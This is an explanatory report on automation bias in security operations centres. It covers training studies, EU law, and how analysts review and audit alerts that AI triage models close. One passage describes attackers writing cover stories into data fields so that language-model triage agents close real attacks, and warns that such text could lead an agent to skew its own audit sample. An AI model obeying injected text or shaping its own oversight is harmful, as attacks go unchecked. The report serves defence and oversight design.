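Chiang and Yin were among the first to test the effect of teaching by comparing people who were taught with people who were not. In their 2021 experiment, which Puppart and Aru summarise, a short text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Their 2022 paper, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied teaching the public about machine learning more generally. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

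The 2021 warning described when the model was likely to be wrong, which is more specific than an account of how models work. An equivalent for Sophos's AACT would be "if an alert category is new to this client, the model receives the same investigation rate for it as for a category that analysts always close". An analyst can act on that warning but not on an explanation of gradient boosting.

Teaching can also increase reliance. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, an earlier version of Leffrang and colleagues' paper, cites a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI in that experiment improved people's results on average, so delegating more was probably sensible, but it would be harmful with a model that is often wrong. It is therefore hard to judge a course by whether analysts follow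 the model more or less afterwards.

Puppart and Aru's experiment shows why both kinds of error have to be counted. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Nineteen students, chosen at random, first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

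| | General introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted right answers | 81% | 63% |

The literacy text lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, which could easily be chance, and acceptance of right answers by 18 points, which was statistically significant. Overall, students who read the text made the right choice on 57% of the answers, compared with 62% in the other group. They became more suspicious, but there is no sign that they became better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

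The experiment is too small to rule out a real benefit. The published figures are compatible with over-reliance falling by as much as 27 points or rising by as much as 13. The literacy text took students only about four minutes to read. Puppart and Aru excluded five students for reading it in less than 30 seconds. Careless readers may well be careless with puzzles too, so dropping them from only one group makes the two groups less comparable.

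General suspicion might also be more useful in a SOC than it was in the puzzles. A student who rejected a right answer was certain to get the puzzle wrong, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining choices. An analyst who doubts a correct "benign" verdict usually just spends time on an unnecessary review. Suppose that the drops of 7 and 18 points were real and also applied to analysts:

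- If one benign verdict in 20 is wrong, analysts would do about 47 unnecessary reviews for each extra wrong verdict they questioned. With the illustrative costs of $20 for a review and $20,000 for a missed attack, that is an excellent bargain.
- If one benign verdict in 1,950 is wrong, as in the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, they would do about 4,800. At the same costs, the reviews would cost almost five times as much as they saved.

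Whether a security operations centre should want its analysts to be more suspicious depends on how often the model is wrong, and analysts can't learn that from a general course on AI.

### A workshop with practice in checking

A longer intervention had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. The pupils then practised on tasks unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a question would get a useful answer, put it to the model, judged the reply and revised the question if necessary.

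Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and three of the six left out information the chatbot needed. Clerc and colleagues analysed the results of 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggested question that lacked information | 67% | 52% |
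| Accepted a complete suggested question | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a question that lacked information | 28% | 59% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

These pupils seem to have been suspicious where it was justified. They accepted significantly fewer of the bad questions, while the small difference for good questions could be chance. But the contrast with the Estonian students is less clear than it looks, because the groups of pupils did not differ significantly on a direct measure of how well they told good questions from bad. The biggest change came after an inadequate answer, when these pupils were twice as likely to ask again.

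Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually, so whole classes either attended the workshop or did not. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If weaker or less interested pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would look better than it should. Scores also improved by only about one point out of 20.

The workshop combined explanation with practice, so its effect can't be credited to either alone. The practice probably mattered, because the things the pupils did more often afterwards were things they had rehearsed. The equivalent for analysts would be practice on cases where the agent's verdict is sometimes wrong.

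Both experiments give another reason to distrust self-ratings. The Estonian students who read the literacy text said they understood better how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did no better with its answers. In the French study, pupils' views of AI had no relation to their scores (a correlation of 0.01). To learn whether a course improves people's decisions, a SOC has to give them cases to decide, because a feedback form only measures whether they liked the course.

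Short lessons seem able to change beliefs. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither, then asked whether they would take health questions to ChatGPT. Those who saw the animation or images knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less than those who saw neither. They were also less willing to ask it risky questions, but just as willing to ask low-risk ones. A SOC would want this selective caution. But the study measured intentions rather than behaviour, and Thurner and colleagues' interviewees also intended to verify.

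### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Doctors resemble analysts more than schoolchildren do, since they make expert judgements from incomplete evidence and a missed case can do serious harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically.

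Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with the usual references. Half of the doctors could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
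|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had correct advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the doctors chose the correct diagnosis in roughly 60% of those cases, compared with 90% when the advice was right. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

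These doctors still showed automation bias after 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training reduced the bias. Without the course, the 14-point drop might have been 30 points, or it might have been the same.

In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors completed up to six cases each, either with a language model or with conventional references only. Those with the model scored 71.4%, and those without it 42.6%. The paper concludes that AI education is critical, but the trial measured the benefit of the model. Like the first trial, it could not measure the benefit of the course, because all the doctors had taken it. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they seem to have left some good advice unused or replaced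 it with something worse. Together, the two trials suggest that people can finish a substantial course and still rely on a model both too much and too little.

A third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a better display could help people who already had training. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a coloured light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different developers. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

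The cues showed doctors which of the six recommendations to doubt, and no course can do that. A SOC could try the same by having a second and third model rate a triage agent's verdicts. The benefit would probably be smaller, because other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than an agent's natural one. If an agent closes an alert because a log is missing, other models without that log may all reach the same verdict. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

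Horowitz told Defense One (May 2026) that a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, suggests that training to reduce automation bias could work for military staff, but added that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces. SOC analysts may be in a similar position to the cadets, since checking suspicious things is already their job. They might therefore learn more from training than members of the public do, or have less to learn.

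### Knowing the model and knowing the network

Discussions of literacy often combine two kinds of knowledge. Analysts use their knowledge of the model to judge when to doubt a verdict, and their knowledge of security and of the organisation's own network to work out what the right verdict is.

The Estonian puzzles show that people can rightly doubt a model's answer and still fail to find the correct one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers from ChatGPT 69 times, but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Random guesses among the four remaining options would have been right about 17 times. Most of the students lacked the mathematics or the patience to work out the right answer.

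One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described nightly backups, which are a similar case. An analyst with model literacy could predict that an agent without a backup schedule will probably flag large encrypted transfers as suspicious. But to determine whether last night's transfer was a backup, the analyst would still need local records like those that settled the FS-02 case.

Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants said that only experts can reliably find errors in a model's output. If so, language models are riskiest for junior analysts, although other participants thought junior staff gained the most from them. But the newcomers' results in Bono's trial suggest that years in the job are a poor measure of this expertise. In the Florida study, students who rated their programming knowledge highly handled wrong advice about programs no better than other students, though these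 were again self-ratings.

A SOC with little time for training will therefore probably gain more from teaching analysts how to investigate and what is normal on its own network than from teaching them how neural networks learn. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of training. Kersten and colleagues found that analysts who gathered evidence in a fixed order were much more often right, which supports the judgement, although they studied investigation without an agent's verdict.

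There is still a good argument for teaching some facts about models, because an analyst can't discover them from the alert. Nothing in an alert shows that its score came from balanced training data, or that the agent searched only seven days of logs. Without those facts, a careful analyst can reason correctly from a false premise. The useful facts are specific to the SOC's own tools, and most would fit on one page:

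| Fact about the model | What the analyst does with it |
|---|---|
| The score predicts whether colleagues would investigate, not whether there is an attack | Gives it little weight as a second opinion |
| The agent cannot see logs from two of the twelve directory servers | Checks those servers directly if the case involves a login |
| The agent writes its confidence as text and nobody has checked its calibration | Ignores the number |
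| Detectors with fewer than ten past alerts share one value | Reads alerts from new detectors without regard to their score |

A SOC can also build some of these facts into its software. If an engineer corrects the scores for the base rate once, analysts don't have to do it themselves. A label such as "no logs collected from this server" would appear when an analyst needs it, whereas a lesson about missing logs may have been six months earlier. The trial with coloured lights supports this approach, since the cues helped doctors who had already learned to evaluate a model's output.

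### From fewer mistakes to fewer breaches

Understanding how models work could prevent only some breaches, even if it improved every decision analysts make. It can't help with attacks whose alerts the model closes automatically, or with attacks that raise no alert.

A correct decision can also fail to prevent a breach, as the escalation at Target did. Wrong decisions often do no lasting harm, because the same attack may raise further alerts, as happened with most of AACT's misses. A study that counts wrong verdicts could therefore overestimate how many breaches training would prevent.

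The effect of training on the number of serious breaches would be very hard to measure directly. Suppose that untrained SOCs have a serious breach once every five years on average, and that training reduces the rate by a fifth. Researchers would need to follow roughly 1,500 SOCs with training and 1,500 without it for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A SOC that wants evidence about its own training has to measure something that comes before a breach, such as how many known attacks its analysts find when the agent has called them benign.

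The studies of individual decisions may also understate the value of literacy. They tested people who accept or reject one piece of advice at a time, but a few people in each SOC decide which alerts the model may close, how large a sample to review and which product to buy. A manager who asks a vendor what "2% false positives" means, or an engineer who notices that automatically closed alerts are going back into the training data as "benign", can affect how every alert is handled. Knowing how models work is relevant to these decisions, and one informed person can be enough.

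## Training analysts to find a model's mistakes

A SOC can warn analysts that a model makes mistakes, let them practise on cases it gets wrong, or keep them used to working without it. Practice on the model's mistakes has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from engineering students running a simulated spacecraft. Warnings take almost no effort but sometimes have no effect. The case for continued manual work rests mostly on inference.

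### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which 616 people played doctors. They sorted images of tissue into diseased and healthy according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on the ten in which one particular colour had a 60% majority. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI. Like the simulated AI, a triage model with a blind spot is right in most cases and consistently wrong about one type of alert.

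The table gives the share of wrong answers on the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI: warned | With the AI: not warned | AI off: warned | AI off: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2. General warning about AI errors | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3. The same general warning | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

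The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment. In the third, which used the same message and task, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Participants in the third experiment who never had an AI got only 4% of these images wrong, and warned participants made about eight times as many of these errors.

By the end, 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on about a third of the images where it was wrong.

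In the first experiment, another group heard that 80% of the recommendations were correct, rather than that 20% were wrong. Participants in that group judged 20% of the images incorrectly. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Bono told analysts that 95% of benign verdicts were right. Still, a SOC loses nothing by telling them instead that one in 20 is wrong.

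A stronger instruction can backfire. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports a study in which 131 people sorted 216 images alone and then, on another day, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was about 90% correct at first, got worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make mistakes. They also told half the participants to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

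The sceptical group gained slightly less from the AI, with *d′* (the measure of how well people tell two things apart) rising by 0.85 compared with 0.89 in the other group. That overall difference is small enough to be chance. However, the sceptical group clearly benefited less from correct advice, while wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The instruction therefore reduced the benefit of good advice and gave no clear protection against bad advice, much as the literacy text did for the Estonian students.

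Unlike a list of the model's known blind spots, a general warning leaves people to work out for themselves which answers to doubt.

### Practice with a machine that fails

In the classic test of exposing trainees to failures, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

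All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. The experiment therefore compares a warning alone with a warning plus experience of the aid failing.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. This is an omission error, like overlooking an attack that a scoring model has ranked low. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap almost vanished (22% against 18%), apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from seeing a real miss.

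At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it (a commission error), and the training made no difference. It had taught students to watch for faults when the aid gave no warning, but not to question the aid's diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of theirs with the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Analysts who practise only on an agent's wrong verdicts may therefore be no better at noticing attacks near the bottom of the queue.

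Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis does seem to reduce commission errors. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. The first group's trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, yet they kept checking nearly everything. The session lasted two hours at most, so the study did not test whether they would still check as much after a month of correct diagnoses.

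The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is compatible with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since a few students still followed the second wrong diagnosis.

Checking the readings did not always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A SOC that measures diligence by how many logs an analyst opened would rate these students as fully diligent.

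Analysts rarely get this kind of experience from the job. In the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, about one in 1,950 closed alerts is a missed attack. An analyst who re-examined 25 closed alerts a day would come across a missed attack every 78 working days on average, and would learn from it only if somebody discovered that the alert was real.

### A short training programme

A SOC could use these results to build a training programme of a day or two, followed by regular practice. None of the spacecraft experiments involved security analysts, so even the parts of the programme with experimental support need testing in a SOC.

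| What the analyst should be able to do | Training | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Triage common alerts without the model | Manual cases with answers, and a test to pass before using the model | Inference |
| Notice an attack that the model ranked low | Practice queues in which the model misses attacks | One experiment with 23 students |
| Reject a wrong verdict | Practice on wrong verdicts, with the right answer straight afterwards | One experiment with 88 students |
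| Accept a right verdict without needless work | Mostly correct verdicts in the same queues, with marks for both kinds of decision | Inference from the cost of general scepticism |
| Name the evidence that a verdict lacks | Trainees write down what each check showed | Inference from the students who looked without seeing |
| Stay in practice | Regular alerts without a verdict, and new wrong cases every few months | Inference, and the interval is a guess |

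Limited evidence suggests that manual skill should come first. Reichenbach and colleagues' students had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid before the experiment. Only about 20% of those with no earlier experience of a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so the test may not be the reason.

Practice queues have to contain far more model errors than real queues, or trainees would see none. Trainers should therefore tell analysts the model's real error rate before they go back to work. Otherwise some may keep overruling the model, like the participants in Malamas and Koutras's study who saw bad advice early.

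The following five items could form part of the final test. The trainee should not know which verdicts are wrong.

1. An agent labels an alert about a script on a laptop benign. Its reasons are that no tool on VirusTotal flags the file and that the office firewall shows no outside connections. The employee was working from home. What evidence is missing?

The answer is the laptop's own record of what the script did and which addresses it contacted. The traffic may never have passed through the office firewall, so the empty search is weak evidence. A new malicious file may also have no detections yet.

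2. An agent labels an alert malicious because the account "j.smith" logged in from a country where the company has no staff. The attached search result is for "j.smith2". What should the analyst do?

*Answer:* The analyst should search again, this time for the account in the alert. The first result isn't evidence about that account, though it may point to a real problem with the other one, which needs its own check.

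3. An employee copied 3,000 files from a shared drive in an hour. The agent's verdict is benign because the employee received a replacement laptop that morning. The IT ticket confirms the replacement, and the logs show that all the files went to that laptop. What else needs checking?

The answer is "nothing," and the analyst should close the alert, citing the ticket and the log. A trainee who spends another 20 minutes on it loses marks.

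4. Among the 20 alerts that the model ranked lowest this morning, three come from one server within 15 minutes. They report a new administrator account, a stopped backup job and disabled security software. Should anyone open them?

   *Answer:* Yes, immediately. Each has common harmless causes, but together they look like preparation for ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

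5. The agent is offline. An employee's account logged in from Lisbon and, 40 minutes later, from Toronto. Which two facts should the analyst look up first?

The analyst first checks whether either address belongs to a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location, in which case the employee may not have moved. The analyst then checks whether the second login came from the employee's usual device, because an intruder with a stolen password normally uses a different one.

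Five items are enough to start a discussion but too few to grade an analyst. An analyst who gets four out of five might have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If ten analysts together get 40 out of 50, the estimate for the team is much narrower, roughly 66% to 90%.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems. It also compares Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A SOC should therefore not expect training to make up for a display that hides which searches the agent ran.

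### Losing the skill to work alone

Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by closing hundreds of routine alerts, but models now handle those alerts. If junior analysts no longer do this work, a SOC may eventually have nobody who can tell when the model is wrong.

*AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals in the United States and Britain whose organisations use AI. Swimlane, which sells security automation, commissioned the survey. Of the respondents, 24% said that AI had limited their ability to build skills, and 47% expected the profession to become harder to enter, including 37% who expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% who expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience.

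A vendor has little reason to exaggerate this problem, although it may gain from appearing frank about it. The survey's greater weakness is that it measured opinions. Job satisfaction was almost the same among respondents who thought AI was building their skills and those who thought it was limiting them, so managers can't use morale to detect a loss of skills. Of the respondents, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but Bono's analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly labelled benign.

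Khan (2025), in *Automated but Atrophied*, describes a university student who saw no need to study because AI could do the assignments, and contrasts this student with experienced security staff who used AI in a 2025 exercise called Tradewinds. Khan suggests that AI extends the abilities of experts but lets those of novices decline. The paper proposes a study but reports no results, so the contrast rests on two anecdotes. Khan also cites a survey in which students who frequently used ChatGPT had lower grades and more memory problems. However, the survey also found that overloaded students used ChatGPT more, so overload could have caused the lower grades and memory problems.

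The opposing argument is that AI speeds up learning, because a junior analyst can ask it to explain an unfamiliar log at any hour. Khan cites Wang and Fan's meta-analysis of 51 studies, which found that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning when teachers gave them suitable guidance. This is better evidence than two anecdotes, but a tutor that helps a student reason is different from an agent that delivers a verdict. The same agent could probably do both. Junior analysts can practise on each routine alert if they commit to a verdict first and then compare it with the agent's.

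Manual practice without feedback could leave analysts repeating the model's errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid tested. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake on 24% of the relevant images after it was switched off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

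A SOC could reserve five routine alerts a day for each junior analyst, hide the model's verdict, and have a senior colleague review some of the answers. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 50 minutes of a shift. Five a day is a guess, and a SOC should adjust it based on how well its juniors do in tests without the model.

How much a SOC automates also matters. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, recommend considering which tasks and processes to automate, how well the automation performs, and whether analysts have been trained to use it. *Humans and Automation* applies these recommendations to incident response and advises choosing the level of automation case by case. A SOC has to measure its model's performance before it can do much of the training, because it can't build realistic practice cases until it knows what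 the model gets wrong.

Analysts may not welcome the role that this training prepares them for. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that most of the interest was in work done entirely by people or entirely by machines, whereas reviewing a model's verdicts involves both. They advise introducing automation gradually.

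### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission later proposed removing that duty from them. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers kept the duty but changed it, so organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff.

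Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an "obligation of means", which concerns an organisation's effort rather than the result. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers do not have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. Article 4 is not limited to high-risk systems, so it covers a SOC in the EU that uses a triage model or agent.

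Article 14 sets human oversight requirements for high-risk systems only. Providers must enable the people overseeing these systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

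Most SOC triage tools probably fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The classification is less clear for a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats, because Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

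Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision or the competencies overseers need. The awareness that Article 14 describes is a modest standard, because most participants in their third experiment noticed the AI's mistakes and many followed it anyway.

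## Choosing what people review and checking what the model closes

Trained analysts can correct only the verdicts they see. A SOC can have people review all, none or a random sample of the alerts a model classifies as benign, or only those that scored just below the cut-off for escalation. Reviewing all of them is rarely possible. In the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, reviewing the 9,756 closed alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,600 hours, twenty times the hours a ten-person team can work in a day.

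### Closing benign verdicts unseen

Microsoft's phishing agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless. Bono argues that this is the right policy because, if people mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts, having them review these emails takes time and attention but adds very little protection.

Based on the trial's figures, analysts would probably catch a fair number of additional attacks if they also reviewed the emails the agent did not flag as malicious. In Bono's less favourable scenario, the agent misses one attack in five, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts who saw only the flagged emails would then catch 70% of all attacks. If they also reviewed the rest and caught 54% of the attacks the agent missed, as they did in the trial, they would catch 81%.

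A SOC that never looks at closed alerts can't find out how often the model is wrong. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network with 26 types of attack and had language models triage the alerts. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they received, but they also closed every alert related to 31% to 44% of the attacks. A manager who tracked only the number of closed alerts would have counted the alerts from those missed attacks as work saved.

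People make errors too, so more review does not always mean more protection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of having analysts check a growing share of the alerts that a system has raised, assuming that they judge 90% of real attacks correctly. With minimal review, 97.1% of attacks lead to action. With full review, only 88.5% do, although the rate of false alarms that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. In that calculation, reviewers lose attacks by dismissing true alerts. Reviewing alerts that the model has already closed can't lose attacks this way, and does harm only by taking time from escalated cases.

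### Adding the reviewer's accuracy to the cost rule

The simple cost rule compares the price of a review with *p* × *L*, where *L* is the loss that the review would avert if the attack is real. That *L* already allows for the chance that the reviewer misses the attack. It is more useful to separate the two. If *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a real attack, and *L* is now the loss averted when they do, a review pays when:

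*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

In Bono's trial, the agent's planted verdicts labelled some attacks benign. Analysts who didn't see the verdicts caught 83% of these attacks, and analysts who did caught 54%. Deference to the model therefore lowers *d* from 0.83 to 0.54, which reduces the expected benefit of a review by about a third. With a $20 review and a $20,000 loss, the threshold rises from about 0.12% to about 0.19%.

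The average closed alert in the example SOC has a 0.05% chance of being an attack, which is below both thresholds. Among reported phishing emails, by contrast, about one benign verdict in 37 is wrong if 12% of the emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall. At that rate, a $20 review pays for itself if catching an attack saves more than about $1,400, even if the analyst defers to the agent as much as Bono's analysts did.

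The table compares the four policies for one day at the example SOC, with a *d* of 0.54. It assumes that three of the five missed attacks are among the 500 closed alerts nearest the cut-off.

| Policy | Reviews | Cost | Attacks caught on average | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all | 9,756 | $195,120 | 2.7 | $54,000 |
| Review none | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| Random sample | 300 | $6,000 | 0.08 | $1,700 |
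| Sample near the cut-off | 300 | $6,000 | 0.97 | $19,400 |

Only the sample of alerts near the cut-off catches enough attacks to justify reviewing it. A SOC has to justify reviewing a random sample by what it learns about the model.

### Alerts the model may not close

Because losses vary so much between alerts, a SOC can also decide in advance which ones the model may not close. In Canale's complete system, software combined the warning signs for each user, machine or service into a risk score and sent alerts with a score of 0.9 or more to analysts without calling the model. The model, Google's Gemini 4, could close any other alert only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

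With these limits, 80% of the attacks that the system detected reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini judged the other 25 attacks in three simulated networks and closed none of them, but it closed four attacks in three new networks. The first result gave limited reassurance, because a model that wrongly closes one attack in ten would still close none of 25 about 7% of the time.

A SOC can also limit the reasons a model may give for closing an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the instructions for AIDA's judging agent allow it to dismiss an alert if the evidence shows a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert contains no sign of an attack. A SOC could apply the same test to any agent's written reasons and have a person review every closure based only on a search that found nothing.

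### What a random audit can find

Suppose that a reviewer checks 300 of the 9,756 closed alerts, chosen at random, and recognises every attack. Five of the closed alerts are attacks, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 300 / 9,756)⁵ ≈ 14%

The sample would include at least one missed attack about one time in seven. A reviewer who catches only 54% of the attacks they review would find one about one time in twelve. For a 95% chance of including at least one missed attack, the SOC would have to sample about 4,400 alerts, or 45% of the day's closures.

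A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the model works. If a program closed all 10,000 alerts, including all 50 attacks, a sample of 300 would still contain no attacks more than one time in five.

Random audits become more informative as the samples add up. A SOC that reviewed 300 closed alerts a week would check about 15,600 in a year, including about eight missed attacks. That is enough to distinguish a model that misses 10% of attacks from one that misses half, but not from one that misses 12%.

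Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that reviewing autonomous triage decisions is especially important in the first 90 to 180 days after a SOC introduces the system. Sophos closes more than half of its own cases autonomously. Early review makes sense for catching crude faults, but reviewing 300 alerts a week would find only two to four missed attacks in that period. Audits should continue at some level afterwards because networks and attackers keep changing.

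Audits are much better at finding common faults in how the model works than at finding missed attacks. If an agent cites evidence about the wrong machine in 5% of its closures, a daily sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of these errors. The same sample would include a missed attack only about one day in a hundred.

Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe daily audits of this kind at Expel, which runs a SOC for its customers. The audits examined the analysts' work, but the method also suits a model. Software draws a random sample from day and night shifts, and an inspector grades each item against a fixed check sheet so that different inspectors reach similar results. When the audits showed that analysts were investigating activity in Amazon's cloud in different ways, Expel automated those steps.

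In Peters and Hencinski's worked example, the inspector checks 20 of about 500 alerts, and the day passes if no more than four have defects. This limit is lenient, because about 63% of days would still pass if analysts mishandled one alert in five. They list the same limit for a sample of three incidents, which could then never fail. Before copying the method, a SOC should work out how bad its triage could get without failing the audit.

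### Finding the attacks that a sample misses

**Sampling near the cut-off** finds more missed attacks per hour than random sampling, as long as the score ranks alerts well. But a reviewer who looks only near the cut-off won't see attacks that the model confidently scores as harmless. In the FS-02 example, a theft that copied the backup's account, time and provider might score close to zero. Some reviews should therefore stay random. Random reviews also let the SOC estimate how many attacks were missed among all closed alerts. Reviews near the cut-off can't provide that estimate because those alerts are riskier than the rest.

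If a triage agent writes its own confidence rating, there may be no meaningful cut-off for choosing which closures people review. A SOC can instead select closures with missing logs, empty searches or several related alerts on one machine. It shouldn't let the agent choose the audit sample. In Canale's simulation, the models closed more attacks when attackers wrote cover stories into fields such as job descriptions, and the same text might lead an agent to leave those closures out of the audit.

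**Planted test alerts** measure recall directly. If a SOC stages 50 attacks and the model closes five, its recall on attacks like these is about 90%, with a plausible range of 78% to 97%. Reviewers would have to check nearly 98,000 closed alerts at random to find 50 missed attacks. A SOC can stage an attack on the network to test the detection tools and the model, or test analysts by showing them an attack with a false "benign" verdict, as in Bono's trial.

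The result applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. Canale's complete system kept 57% to 61% of attacks in the main tests, but only 17% of attacks whose types were not used to tune it. Testers should therefore keep adding attacks that nobody used to build or adjust the model. Someone must also keep a private list of the tests, so that a planted alert doesn't set off a real emergency response or end up in the training data. In a system that updates as quickly as AACT, even a brief test could change the scores of real alerts.

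In a **blind second review**, another analyst judges the alert without seeing the model's verdict or a colleague's decision. The best evidence for this method is indirect. Bono's control group, which saw no verdicts, caught more of the planted misses but also raised more false alarms. At the trial's rates, if a review costs $20, hiding the verdict costs less per attack caught as long as following up a false alarm costs less than about $80. Reviewers also need a mix of closed and escalated alerts, because they would soon learn that a queue of only closed alerts is almost all harmless.

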